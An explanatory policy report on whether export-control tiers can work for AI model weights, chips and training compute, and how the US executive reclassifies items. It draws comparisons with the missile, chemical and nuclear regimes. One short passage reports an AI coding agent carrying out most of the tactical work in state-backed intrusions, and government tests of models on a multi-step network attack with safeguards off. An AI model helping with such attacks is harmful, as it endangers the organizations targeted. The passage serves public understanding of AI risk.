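# Export control tiers for AI model weights and training compute: whether they can work, and how long executive changes last

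## Background: export controls, model weights and computing power

An export control is a rule that requires a government license to send a given item abroad or release it to a foreigner at home. Most export controls cover weapons, the parts and know-how that go into them, and civilian goods that an army could also use. Blueprints, software and even a technical explanation in a meeting can also need a license. In the early 2020s the United States tightened its controls on the chips used to train AI systems, and it has since made two attempts to control AI models themselves, both of which it withdrew.

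Governments have long tried to keep technology at home, with mixed success. Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century, and prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get around the bans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The modern American system dates from 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. In 1949, early in the Cold War, Congress passed its first comprehensive peacetime controls, with the stated aims of protecting the domestic economy, furthering foreign policy and guarding national security.

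### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian goods, defines exports broadly. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an export includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, "in any manner", and any release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, called a deemed export. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person learns controlled technology by looking at an item or in conversation. Anyone who uses a password or similar "access information" to cause a release needs the same permission as someone who ships the technology.

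So when a Chinese engineer reads controlled source code in a California laboratory, that counts as an export to China. The rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs and a person cannot easily read. Typing a question into an AI model is much closer to running a program than to reading one, which is one reason controls on the use of models fit poorly into this framework.

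Nationality matters too, and the two main US systems define it differently. Commerce looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The State Department looks at every country where the person has held either, according to *Key Definitions*, Boston College's glossary for its researchers. If a former Iranian citizen is now a Canadian citizen, Commerce treats that person as Canadian, while State treats them as both Canadian and Iranian.

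The rules still apply after an item leaves the United States. They cover reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes in who has an item or how it is used within one foreign country. BIS also claims authority over some goods that have never been in the United States, because a foreign factory made them with American technology or equipment. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule, and Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, a legal note from early 2025, explains how BIS extended it to AI models trained on American chips.

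### Two systems, Commerce and State

The State Department controls military items through the US Munitions List, under the Arms Export Control Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, along with some defense articles. It does so through the Commerce Control List, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Exporters classifying an item search State's list before Commerce's, as Lehigh University instructs its researchers to do. Exports of items on the Munitions List almost always need a license, according to a guide for multinational companies on the legal-news site Mondaq, while the requirement for items under Commerce's control depends largely on the destination, the recipient and the use. Other departments have narrower roles. Energy helps run the nuclear controls, Treasury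 administers sanctions, and Defense reviews license applications that the others refer to it.

The boundary between the two lists changes. On September 30, 2026, the State Department proposed removing certain items from the Munitions List, according to *Export Control*, a running digest from the law firm Thompson Hine. Items removed from that list usually come under the Commerce Department's more flexible rules.

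Each entry on the Commerce list has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The code 3A090, for example, covers advanced chips. An entry's license requirement determines who must apply for permission, and its review policy determines how officials judge the applications. Review policies range from a presumption of approval through case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. BIS can change the review policy without changing the license requirement. It did so in January 2026 for certain semiconductors bound for China and Macau, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters of those chips still had to apply, but officials no longer presumed denial.

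BIS has several other instruments. A license exception is a standing permission for shipments that meet set conditions. The Entity List names foreign organizations that exporters may not supply without a license. Country Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries, even if the buyer is in Germany or Malaysia.

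Finally, BIS can tell a single company by letter that it now needs a license. The government does not publish these "is-informed" letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment that sell to China, and they often come before a broader public rule.

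The Constitution gives Congress authority over foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated part of that authority to the President. For decades it did so through laws that expired. When the Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed for the last time in 2001, presidents kept controls on dual-use exports in force until 2018 by declaring a national emergency and using their emergency economic powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) has no expiry date, so presidents no longer need emergency powers to maintain these controls. However, the controls themselves are regulations, guidance documents and letters that later officials can rewrite.

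### The four international arrangements

A national export control achieves little if another country sells the same thing. For this reason, the United States and its main European allies set up a coordinating committee, COCOM, in 1949 to align their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc. Four arrangements do similar work today. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear exports, the Australia Group covers technologies relevant to chemical and biological weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and certain dual-use goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles, drones and their components.

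The MTCR shows how such a body works. The United States and six other countries founded it in 1987, and it now has 35 partners. It is voluntary and grants no licenses. The partners agree on guidelines and a common list, and each government applies them under its own law. The list has two categories. Category I includes complete drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, and partners should refuse to export these except on "rare occasions". Category II covers less sensitive items, which partners have more freedom to export. China is not a partner, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines.

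National control lists draw directly on international ones. The items that BIS controls for national-security reasons are also on the Wassenaar list, according to a separate Congressional Research Service brief.

### Weights, training compute and chips

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process vast quantities of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model, train it further, or give copies to others. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

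Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators have most often used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which BIS chose in 2025 to identify advanced models. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach that threshold at full speed. Real chips run below their peak, so training would take longer. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The chip in this example would have a TPP of 16,000 if it performed its 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

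Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own computers and customers use the model over the internet. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the leading American models in mid-2026 were closed and the leading Chinese models were open. American developers, and increasingly their government, could therefore cut off customers' access, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

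A government that wants to limit who has advanced AI can therefore control chips, weights, or remote access to finished models or rented computing power. Chips fit the traditional idea of an export because they are physically shipped. Weights fit it less well, though sending a file abroad is plainly a transmission. Remote access hardly fits at all, and BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in Southeast Asia instead, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

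### Why governments connect AI with weapons and cyberattack

The official case for the chip controls is military. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) cites the use of advanced chips in new weapon systems and the military applications of AI and advanced computing. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the bureau also told exporters to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence when a data center trains AI models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. These statements concern potential uses of computing power and do not by themselves show how much difference AI makes to a weapons program.

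There is more evidence about cyberattacks. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organizations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls this the first public case of a largely autonomous attack at scale. But only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the model's findings by hand because it invented some of them.

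Later tests suggest that models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. In July, British and American government testers ran models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. The strongest closed models completed the whole attack six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help.

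Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey point out that the attacks seen so far relied on unpatched systems and default passwords, and they suspect that some of the AI companies' warnings serve to attract investment. That suspicion does not apply to the July results, which came from governments. They also argue that the same skills help attackers and defenders, which makes the models dual-use. A government that withholds a model from an enemy may also be withholding it from an ally's hospital or power company.

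Controls on computing power look feasible partly because few places supply it. According to figures Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the computing power used to build and run the most advanced systems. Model weights have no such bottleneck once someone publishes them.

### The position in December 2026

The United States controls exports of advanced chips, especially to companies from China and the other D:5 countries. Since November 19, a rule has also controlled rented access to those chips when a data center provides such companies with more than a set amount of computing power (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The same rule deleted ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights that BIS created in January 2025 but declined to enforce, so no entry on the Commerce list now covers weights. In June, the Commerce Department ordered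 Anthropic by unpublished letter to stop giving foreigners access to two of its models, and lifted the restrictions 18 days later (AFP, *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*, 2026). Outside the export lists, a federal framework also applies to the release of new models. In October, Conner described it as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). At that point, the administration had not released the framework's text, and it was unclear which models it covered.

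On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term keeps the old legal definition for now, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), and only Congress can change the definition in statute. In its November rule, BIS therefore uses "SI models" to mean AI models of any kind, including quite modest ones.

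Export control policy has been unsettled over the past two years. In a review of January 2025 to June 2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) listed one major rule that BIS published and then informally dropped, another that it published and then paused, and a growing use of export controls for foreign policy more than for security. Older controls on missiles and munitions sort items or destinations into tiers, and each tier has one rule on who needs a license and how officials judge the applications. Can a government sort model weights and computing power in the same way, and do the tiers last if the executive sets them at its own discretion?

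## What a tier is and what makes one work

A tier of items or destinations has a boundary, which determines what belongs in it, and a consequence, which is its license requirement and review policy. For the MTCR's Category I, the boundary is the ability to carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometers, and the consequence is almost certain refusal. A government can change either part. A company selling a drone that carries 550 kilograms would benefit if the government raised the payload boundary to 600 kilograms, or if it kept the boundary but replaced the refusal with case-by-case review.

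The word "tier" also has a weaker, official meaning. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) divides the group's list of dual-use goods into tier 1, a second tier of sensitive items, and a small subset of very sensitive ones. Participating states control all of them, and the tiers mainly determine what governments report to each other. For tier 1, they report refusals in bulk twice a year. For the second tier, they report each refusal within 60 days and also report, in bulk, the licenses they grant. For the very sensitive subset, they promise "extreme vigilance", which each government applies by its own criteria.

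### Items, destinations and end uses

Governments sort items, destinations and uses separately, and it is easy to confuse the three because one shipment can fall under all of them.

Item tiers sort exports by what they are, and destination tiers by who governs the place they are going to. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, will not send reactors or enrichment equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all of that country's nuclear activities. In 2008 the group left its list of items unchanged but agreed to let India receive such items for its inspected civilian plants, although India has nuclear weapons and other plants that inspectors do not see.

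An end-use control, also known as a catch-all control, applies to items that are on no list. Under the MTCR guidelines, a government must require a license for an unlisted item once its officials have told the exporter that the item may be meant for a missile or drone that delivers weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must report it, and officials then decide whether to require a license. The United States has had a catch-all control for missiles since President George H. W. Bush announced it in December 1990. The is-informed letter is one way to apply it to a single company.

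The Commerce Control List combines all three. According to a 2006 description by the U.S. Department of Commerce, exporters needed a license to send any item listed for missile reasons to any country except Canada. Officials judged case by case whether the export would make a "material contribution" to the spread of missiles, and refused if it would. The catch-all rule applied separately, to unlisted goods. An exporter therefore can't learn much from a list entry without also knowing the destination and the customer.

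Officials can also treat the same item differently depending on its destination. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that a memorandum from President Biden allowed more flexible, case-by-case review of some of the most sensitive missile and drone exports to partners with strong export controls of their own. The American rule on advanced chips depends on where a buyer's parent company is based, so it is a control on the user, although it takes its list of countries from a destination tier.

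### The missile regime, with three drones

The MTCR guidelines restrict Category I exports most heavily. Governments should apply "a strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever their purpose, and may not export factories for making Category I items. On the rare occasions when a government approves another Category I export, it must first obtain binding promises from the receiving country's government. It must also take responsibility itself for ensuring that the buyer uses the item only as stated.

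For everything on the list, in either category, officials weigh six factors:

- the general risk of spreading weapons of mass destruction
- the abilities and aims of the receiving country's missile and space programs
- how much the export could add to a delivery system for such weapons
- the stated end use, with the receiving government's assurances
- any relevant international agreements
- the chance that terrorists get hold of the item

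Category II items face no presumption of denial unless a government judges, on persuasive information, that the buyer intends to use them to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Since 2020 the United States has treated some slower Category I drones as Category II.

The boundary depends on how the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines payload and range. Payload is the total mass a drone can carry that does not help keep it flying, so cameras and bombs count but fuel does not. Range is the longest one-way distance it can fly with full tanks, at its most efficient speed and height, in still air. Governments must also account for the drone's ability to trade off payload and range. A drone therefore belongs in Category I if it can carry at least 500 kilograms in addition to the fuel it needs to fly 300 kilometers.

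Take three invented drones.

The maker of a surveillance drone advertises a payload of 400 kilograms, which is below the 500-kilogram threshold, and a range of 2,000 kilometers on 600 kilograms of fuel. However, the drone can lift 1,000 kilograms of fuel and cargo combined, and it burns about 0.3 kilograms of fuel per kilometer. A 300-kilometer flight needs roughly 90 kilograms of fuel, which leaves about 900 for cargo. Swapping only 100 kilograms of fuel for cargo would let the drone carry 500 kilograms for more than 1,600 kilometers. The drone is therefore Category I unless its airframe cannot physically hold the extra cargo.

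A smaller drone carries 100 kilograms for 1,000 kilometers on 150 kilograms of fuel. Its total load is 250 kilograms, so replacing fuel with payload cannot bring its payload to 500. It falls in Category II, which includes every complete drone with a range of 300 kilometers or more, whatever its payload. A radio link that fails after 200 kilometers would not take it off the list, because the definition of range ignores data links and operating restrictions.

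The third drone is a self-flying crop sprayer with a 30-liter tank and a range of only 10 kilometers. It is still in Category II, because the list includes drones that can fly on their own, or beyond the operator's sight, and carry a sprayer holding more than 20 liters. With a 15-liter tank and no room for a larger one, it would be on neither list, and a government could stop its export only through the catch-all rule.

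### Chemicals and nuclear equipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects its members' compliance. The criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* are based on how useful a chemical is for making weapons and how much civilian industry needs it. Schedule 1 chemicals have "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Industry does not make Schedule 2 chemicals in large commercial quantities, but it may make Schedule 3 chemicals at that scale.

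| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Ricin | Thiodiglycol, from which chemists can make mustard gas | Phosgene |
| Civilian use | Biomedical research | Inks, dyes, resins | Plastics, farm chemicals |
| Exports | To member states only, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with 30 days' notice | To member states only | To non-members too, with a certificate of end use |
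| Main quantity limit | A country may hold at most 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together | Plants declare amounts above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

The examples come from the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, and the Schedule 1 rules come from the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

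Phosgene is in the lightest schedule even though armies have used it as a weapon. Plastics makers need so much of it that strict limits would cost a great deal, so the Convention requires only declarations and inspections. Even Schedule 1 has an exception for a civilian use. Laboratories use tiny amounts of the toxin saxitoxin for medical diagnosis, so a shipment of 5 milligrams or less for that purpose does not need 30 days' notice. The schedules only list chemicals for governments and inspectors to watch, and a poison on none of them still counts as a chemical weapon if someone makes it to use as a weapon.

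The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments include most of the countries that sell nuclear technology, keeps two lists, which it describes in its own history, published by the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The trigger list covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing the material that goes into reactors and bombs. It is called the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers a requirement for inspections in the receiving country. The dual-use list covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, and the group words its entries narrowly to include only items that are "significant" and "controllable". Under the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, governments should refuse to export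 these goods when there is an unacceptable risk that the buyer will divert them to a weapons program.

### Five conditions for a workable tier

International controls on technology assume that governments can know whom to control against, control the transfer, and define the items, according to Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Oxford thesis. A destination tier depends mainly on the first assumption. An item tier depends more on the other two, and it is possible to be more precise about what they require. An exporter has to classify a product before shipping it. Each refusal costs somebody a sale, so the class should contain the dangerous products and few others. Buyers will look for ways around the boundary, or for another seller. And the officials who write the lists need time to revise them. An item tier is therefore likely to work if:

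1. the exporter or an official can measure the parameter before the transfer;
2. the parameter tracks the danger;
3. buyers cannot easily split or disguise the item to get below the boundary;
4. the value that marks a dangerous item changes slowly;
5. few suppliers operate outside the scheme.

The evidence for this list is limited because it comes from a handful of schemes, and much of it is reported by the governments that run them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reports that its members have refused listed items to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons. That could mean the controls are well targeted, but the count leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. Cases where a scheme broke one of the conditions are more informative.

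Nobody can measure a buyer's intentions the way engineers can calculate a drone's range from its design. In 2003 the Wassenaar states agreed to require licenses for unlisted dual-use goods going to countries under an arms embargo, if officials told the exporter that the goods might have a "military end-use". They left each government to define the term (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018). Companies received a list of 35 warning signs instead of a threshold, such as a customer who turns down routine installation or training, or who wants a product far too capable for the stated purpose. None of these signs is meant to lead to automatic refusal. Such a control can stop a sale when an intelligence service or an alert salesperson notices something, so it is a useful backstop to a list of controlled goods. It would be a poor substitute for one, because most exporters will never have the information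 they need to apply it.

**Tracking the danger.** The MTCR's founders were concerned only with nuclear weapons. An early nuclear warhead is heavy, so a 500-kilogram payload is a reasonable measure of that danger. It is a bad measure for chemical and biological weapons, which a light drone with a sprayer could spread, so the crop-spraying drone above is on the list despite its short range. Tank size is also a crude measure, because nearly everyone who buys a drone with a 30-liter sprayer wants to spray a field. Putting these drones in Category II reduces the burden on farm sales, because officials can approve an ordinary one without first overcoming a presumption of denial.

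**Splitting and disguise.** Before 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had only its trigger list. In the early 1990s it became clear that a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been running a secret weapons program. The group does not name the country, which was Iraq. Much of the effort was buying unlisted dual-use goods and using them to build items on the trigger list. The trigger list's boundary was clear and tracked the danger, but a patient buyer could get around it one part at a time. The group responded by writing the dual-use list.

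Other schemes have rules against the same trick. Under the MTCR, a larger system that contains a Category I item becomes Category I itself, unless the item can't be removed or copied. The Chemical Weapons Convention usually exempts weak mixtures, unless the chemical is easy enough to recover and the amount large enough to pose a risk. Its quantity thresholds are easier to get around because they apply to each plant separately. If the threshold for a chemical is 100 kilograms a year, a company must declare a plant that uses 120 kilograms, but splitting that use equally between two plants would keep both below the threshold.

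A tier works better when the meaning of its threshold changes slowly. A missile that flies 300 kilometers threatens a neighbor as much now as it did in 1987, but other thresholds lose their meaning as ordinary products improve. If performance doubles every two years, an ordinary product with a quarter of the controlled performance will reach the threshold in four years, and officials will have to raise the threshold or license consumer goods. Governments have had to raise the performance thresholds for computers many times for this reason. In 2025 the Wassenaar states raised the energy density at which they control rechargeable batteries, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

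List-making is often slower than that. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took from 2010 to 2013 to complete a full review, which produced 54 amendments. The group, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement all decide by consensus, which has become harder to reach. The MTCR held no plenary meeting in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair. When some European governments could not get certain emerging technologies onto the international lists, they put them on national lists, and in September 2025 the EU adopted those controls for all its members. This avoids the delay, but fewer countries apply the controls.

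**Few outside suppliers.** According to the Congressional Research Service, press and expert reports name China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of Category I drones. Neither country belongs to the MTCR, though the Emirati government told the service in 2018 that it did not export such systems. A buyer that Washington turns down may therefore be able to buy elsewhere, and advocates of looser American rules have argued that the restrictions mostly hurt American manufacturers. Members of a regime can undercut each other too. A Wassenaar state may approve a sale that another member refused within the past three years, though it must notify the other members if the item is in the second tier. A 2001 account by the U.S. Department of Commerce describes a stricter practice for missiles, in which MTCR members honor each other's refusals.

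Publication removes the limit on suppliers. The MTCR list does not cover technology or software "in the public domain", which means that its owner has made it available without restricting its further spread. Copyrighted material can still qualify. Governments can still control the hardware, but once a design is public, anyone with a copy can supply it.

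## How the executive moves an item from one tier to another

To reclassify an item is to treat it as being in a different tier, and US officials can do this in five ways. They can amend a control list, keep the list entry but judge applications by a different standard, reinterpret a definition, write to one company, or announce that they will not enforce a rule. Only the first necessarily changes a control list, and the table splits it in two because Commerce and State follow different procedures. The Federal Register is the government's daily journal, where departments publish their rules.

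| Route | Who decides | Other departments | Does the public see it? | When it takes effect | How officials undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the Commerce list | BIS | Defense and State must agree to a temporary entry for a new item | Yes, in the Federal Register | As early as the day of publication | Another rule; a temporary entry also lapses by itself |
| Amend the Munitions List | State | Defense and others advise | Yes, in the Federal Register | For removals, at least 30 days after notice to Congress | Another rule |
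| Change the review policy | BIS | Several help judge applications | Yes, if BIS amends the regulations | On the date in the rule | Another rule |
| Reinterpret a definition | The department that runs the list | Varies | Sometimes, as guidance or an advisory opinion | At once | New guidance |
| Send an is-informed letter | BIS or the Commerce Secretary | The regulation names none | Not unless the company or a leak reveals it | When the company receives it | A second letter |
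| Announce non-enforcement | The department that runs the rule | Varies | Yes | At once | Another announcement |

### Commerce's exemption from the usual procedure

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), most federal agencies publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before the final rule takes effect. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. In 2018 Congress exempted Commerce's export controls from both the APA's rulemaking procedure and its chapter on court review, except in a few enforcement matters (50 U.S.C. § 4821, part of ECRA). The Export Administration Act of 1979 had also exempted Commerce from court review under the APA, and no other major export control statute did so, according to a report from the National Academies Press.

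Section 4821 keeps one check, which requires the President to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR and explain the reasons for it. The section does not give the committees a vote. A letter to a company or a new interpretation of an existing definition does not amend the regulations, so it does not require this notice.

### Adding a new technology to the Commerce list

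Congress asked for more care with "emerging and foundational technologies", which are essential to national security but not yet on certain existing control lists. Section 4817 of the U.S. Code's Title 50 sets out the procedure:

1. The President leads a standing process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify these technologies. The agencies draw on public information, classified intelligence, reviews of foreign investments and Commerce's advisory committees.
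2. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. The process must include a period for public comment.
3. Commerce sets the controls, taking account of who would use the technology and for what. At a minimum it must require a license for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. It may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".
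4. The State Department proposes the technology to the relevant international regime. If the regime has not listed it after three years, the agency in charge may decide whether national security justifies continuing the control alone.

Commerce must also report to Congress at least every 180 days. Steps 2 and 4 deal with the problem of outside suppliers.

The procedure has been slow in practice. Commerce asked for comments first on what counts as emerging and then, in August 2020, on what counts as foundational. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later criticized the department for doing nothing further, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. BIS now has an Emerging Technology Division that assesses how mature a technology is, how far ahead the United States is,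 and whether buyers can get it abroad.

BIS can list a new item more quickly by using the 0Y521 series, a group of temporary codes modeled on a miscellaneous category in the Munitions List. It created the series in April 2012 in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. The Y stands for a letter that varies with the kind of item, so software goes under 0D521. Commerce can use the series if Defense and State agree that an item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. Exporters then need a license for every country except Canada, and officials judge applications case by case. The entry expires after a year unless BIS extends it, which it can do only if the government has proposed the control to an international regime. If the entry expires, the item becomes EAR99, the class for items that are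 subject to the regulations but not on the list.

BIS used the series in January 2020 for software that trains a neural network to find objects in aerial and satellite images. The control covered only software that met all four technical criteria in the notice, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). For example, the software had to let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses in the images, and then train the network on those samples. The control took effect on the day of publication, and BIS accepted comments for the next two months. BIS was still extending the entry in January 2022.

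This is the only route with a built-in expiry date. If officials do nothing, the control ends, whereas an ordinary entry stays on the list until somebody removes it. The law firm Mayer Brown suggested in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that BIS could use the series for AI models once it had decided which technical parameters were of concern. Every developer would then know where the threshold was.

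### Moving items on and off the Munitions List

The President decides what belongs on the Munitions List and has delegated the job to the State Department. Section 2778 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the core of the Arms Export Control Act, requires periodic reviews to find items that no longer need such strict control. Before an item leaves the list, the President must give the foreign affairs committees of both houses 30 days' notice and describe any controls that will apply to it instead. The section sets no such waiting period for adding an item, so State can add items faster than it can remove them. Courts cannot review State's decision to designate something as a defense article.

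The 2025 revisions are an ordinary example of this work. On January 17, three days before President Trump replaced President Biden, the State Department published an interim rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), with a 60-day comment period and an effective date of September 15. State applied the same test throughout, under which an item belongs on the list if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" or, in the case of weapons, has an inherently military function.

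Some antennas that resist jamming failed that test. Civilian users increasingly need them to protect satellite navigation, other countries that make them do not treat them as munitions, and no international regime controls them. The State Department therefore removed antennas of this type designed for navigation from the munitions list. It also narrowed the entry for other fast-switching antennas to those that can redirect their beam in under one millisecond. The previous limit was 50 milliseconds. Any tier based on performance needs changes like these to keep its threshold in line with ordinary products.

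State also added underwater drones that weigh more than 3,000 pounds and can operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. Several commenters objected that oceanographers and oil companies use such vessels. State explained the thresholds in its final rule, published in August. It estimated that 3,000 pounds was the smallest size that would allow significant weapons. Information for directing a drone on a military mission typically becomes outdated after about a day, and a vessel moving at three knots covers about 70 nautical miles in that time. State kept the entry but created a license exemption for drones of up to 8,000 pounds on certain civilian jobs, as long as no foreigner takes over their ownership, registration or control.

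The comments also showed that one paragraph of the January rule still covered some of the antennas State had meant to release, and State corrected it. State made other changes without asking for comment, such as taking lead-free birdshot off the list. It relies on the APA's exception for military and foreign affairs functions because the Arms Export Control Act has no general exemption from the APA like Commerce's.

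Items move from State to Commerce gradually. Existing State licenses that cover only transferred items can stay valid for up to three years, and exporters could apply to Commerce as soon as State published the final rule. The Trump administration kept most of a rule that the previous administration had issued in its last week. This is a single, technical case, but it shows that a reclassification can survive a change of president.

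### Changing the review policy

The regulations state the review policy for some items, including chips such as Nvidia's H200, whose policy BIS changed in January 2026. To change such a policy, BIS has to amend the regulations and notify the two committees. The change can affect trade as much as delisting would, or hardly at all, depending on how officials apply the new policy. Under case-by-case review, they can approve nearly all applications or nearly none without amending the rule, so outsiders can tell little about its effect until officials start deciding applications.

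Commerce handles applications under a 1995 executive order that lets Defense, State and Energy take part in the decisions and sends disagreements to a committee. Under section 4822 of the U.S. Code, the committee may decide by majority vote on the hottest parts of jet engines, commercial communications satellites, and emerging or foundational technology. For emerging technology applications, Commerce must also consider the Director of National Intelligence's reporting on the threat.

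### Reinterpreting a definition

Officials can move an item to another tier by reinterpreting a definition that its list entry depends on. The United States did this in 2020, when it began treating some Category I drones as Category II without a change to the text of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. Several controls required a license for exports that would help someone use a missile or a chemical weapon, but because of the "and", they applied only when the customer's project involved all six activities. In *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), BIS replaced the word "use" in those controls with the six activities joined by "or", so that repairing a missile was enough to trigger the requirement. BIS did this openly, by amending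 the text, because reinterpretation works only where the wording is loose and the "and" left little room for it.

The terms "export" and "release" are looser. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. According to Mayer Brown, industry relied widely on those opinions, and they were still on BIS's website in June 2026, when Commerce treated access to a model as a release in a letter to Anthropic. Commerce did not have to withdraw the old opinions first. A later official could return to them just as easily, and a company that has built its business on one reading has no transition period like the three years State allowed in 2025.

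### Writing to one company

The end-use controls give BIS the power to send is-informed letters, so a letter can cover items that are not on any control list. The controls for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons already had is-informed clauses when *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) made their wording uniform. The 2021 rule added a similar clause for military intelligence.

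The current text of that clause is in section 744.22 of the EAR, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. BIS may require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is "an unacceptable risk" that it will be put to a military-intelligence use in China, Russia, Iran or several other named countries. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS can therefore move an unlisted product from no license requirement to near-certain refusal in a day by sending one letter.

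BIS can give notice in the Federal Register instead of by private letter. If it writes privately, the recipient's competitors may go on selling an equivalent product, and other exporters can't tell whether their own products are at risk. A private letter may be sensible when the danger lies in one customer of one supplier, but it makes less sense when several companies sell the dangerous capability. Just Security criticized the letter to Anthropic on these grounds and urged Commerce to publish guidance on the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models might pose it too.

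### Declining to enforce a rule

Commerce can also leave a rule in place and announce that it will not enforce it, as it did in May 2025 with the rule on model weights. This is the quickest way to loosen a control, but it protects exporters the least. Violating the rule is still unlawful under ECRA, so a company that exports without a license relies on current and future officials to honor the announcement. Non-enforcement also causes confusion about whether the rule still exists. A *Harvard Law Review* essay on the June order, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, describes the model-weights rule as rescinded in May 2025, whereas Mayer Brown describes it as one the administration had a policy of not enforcing.

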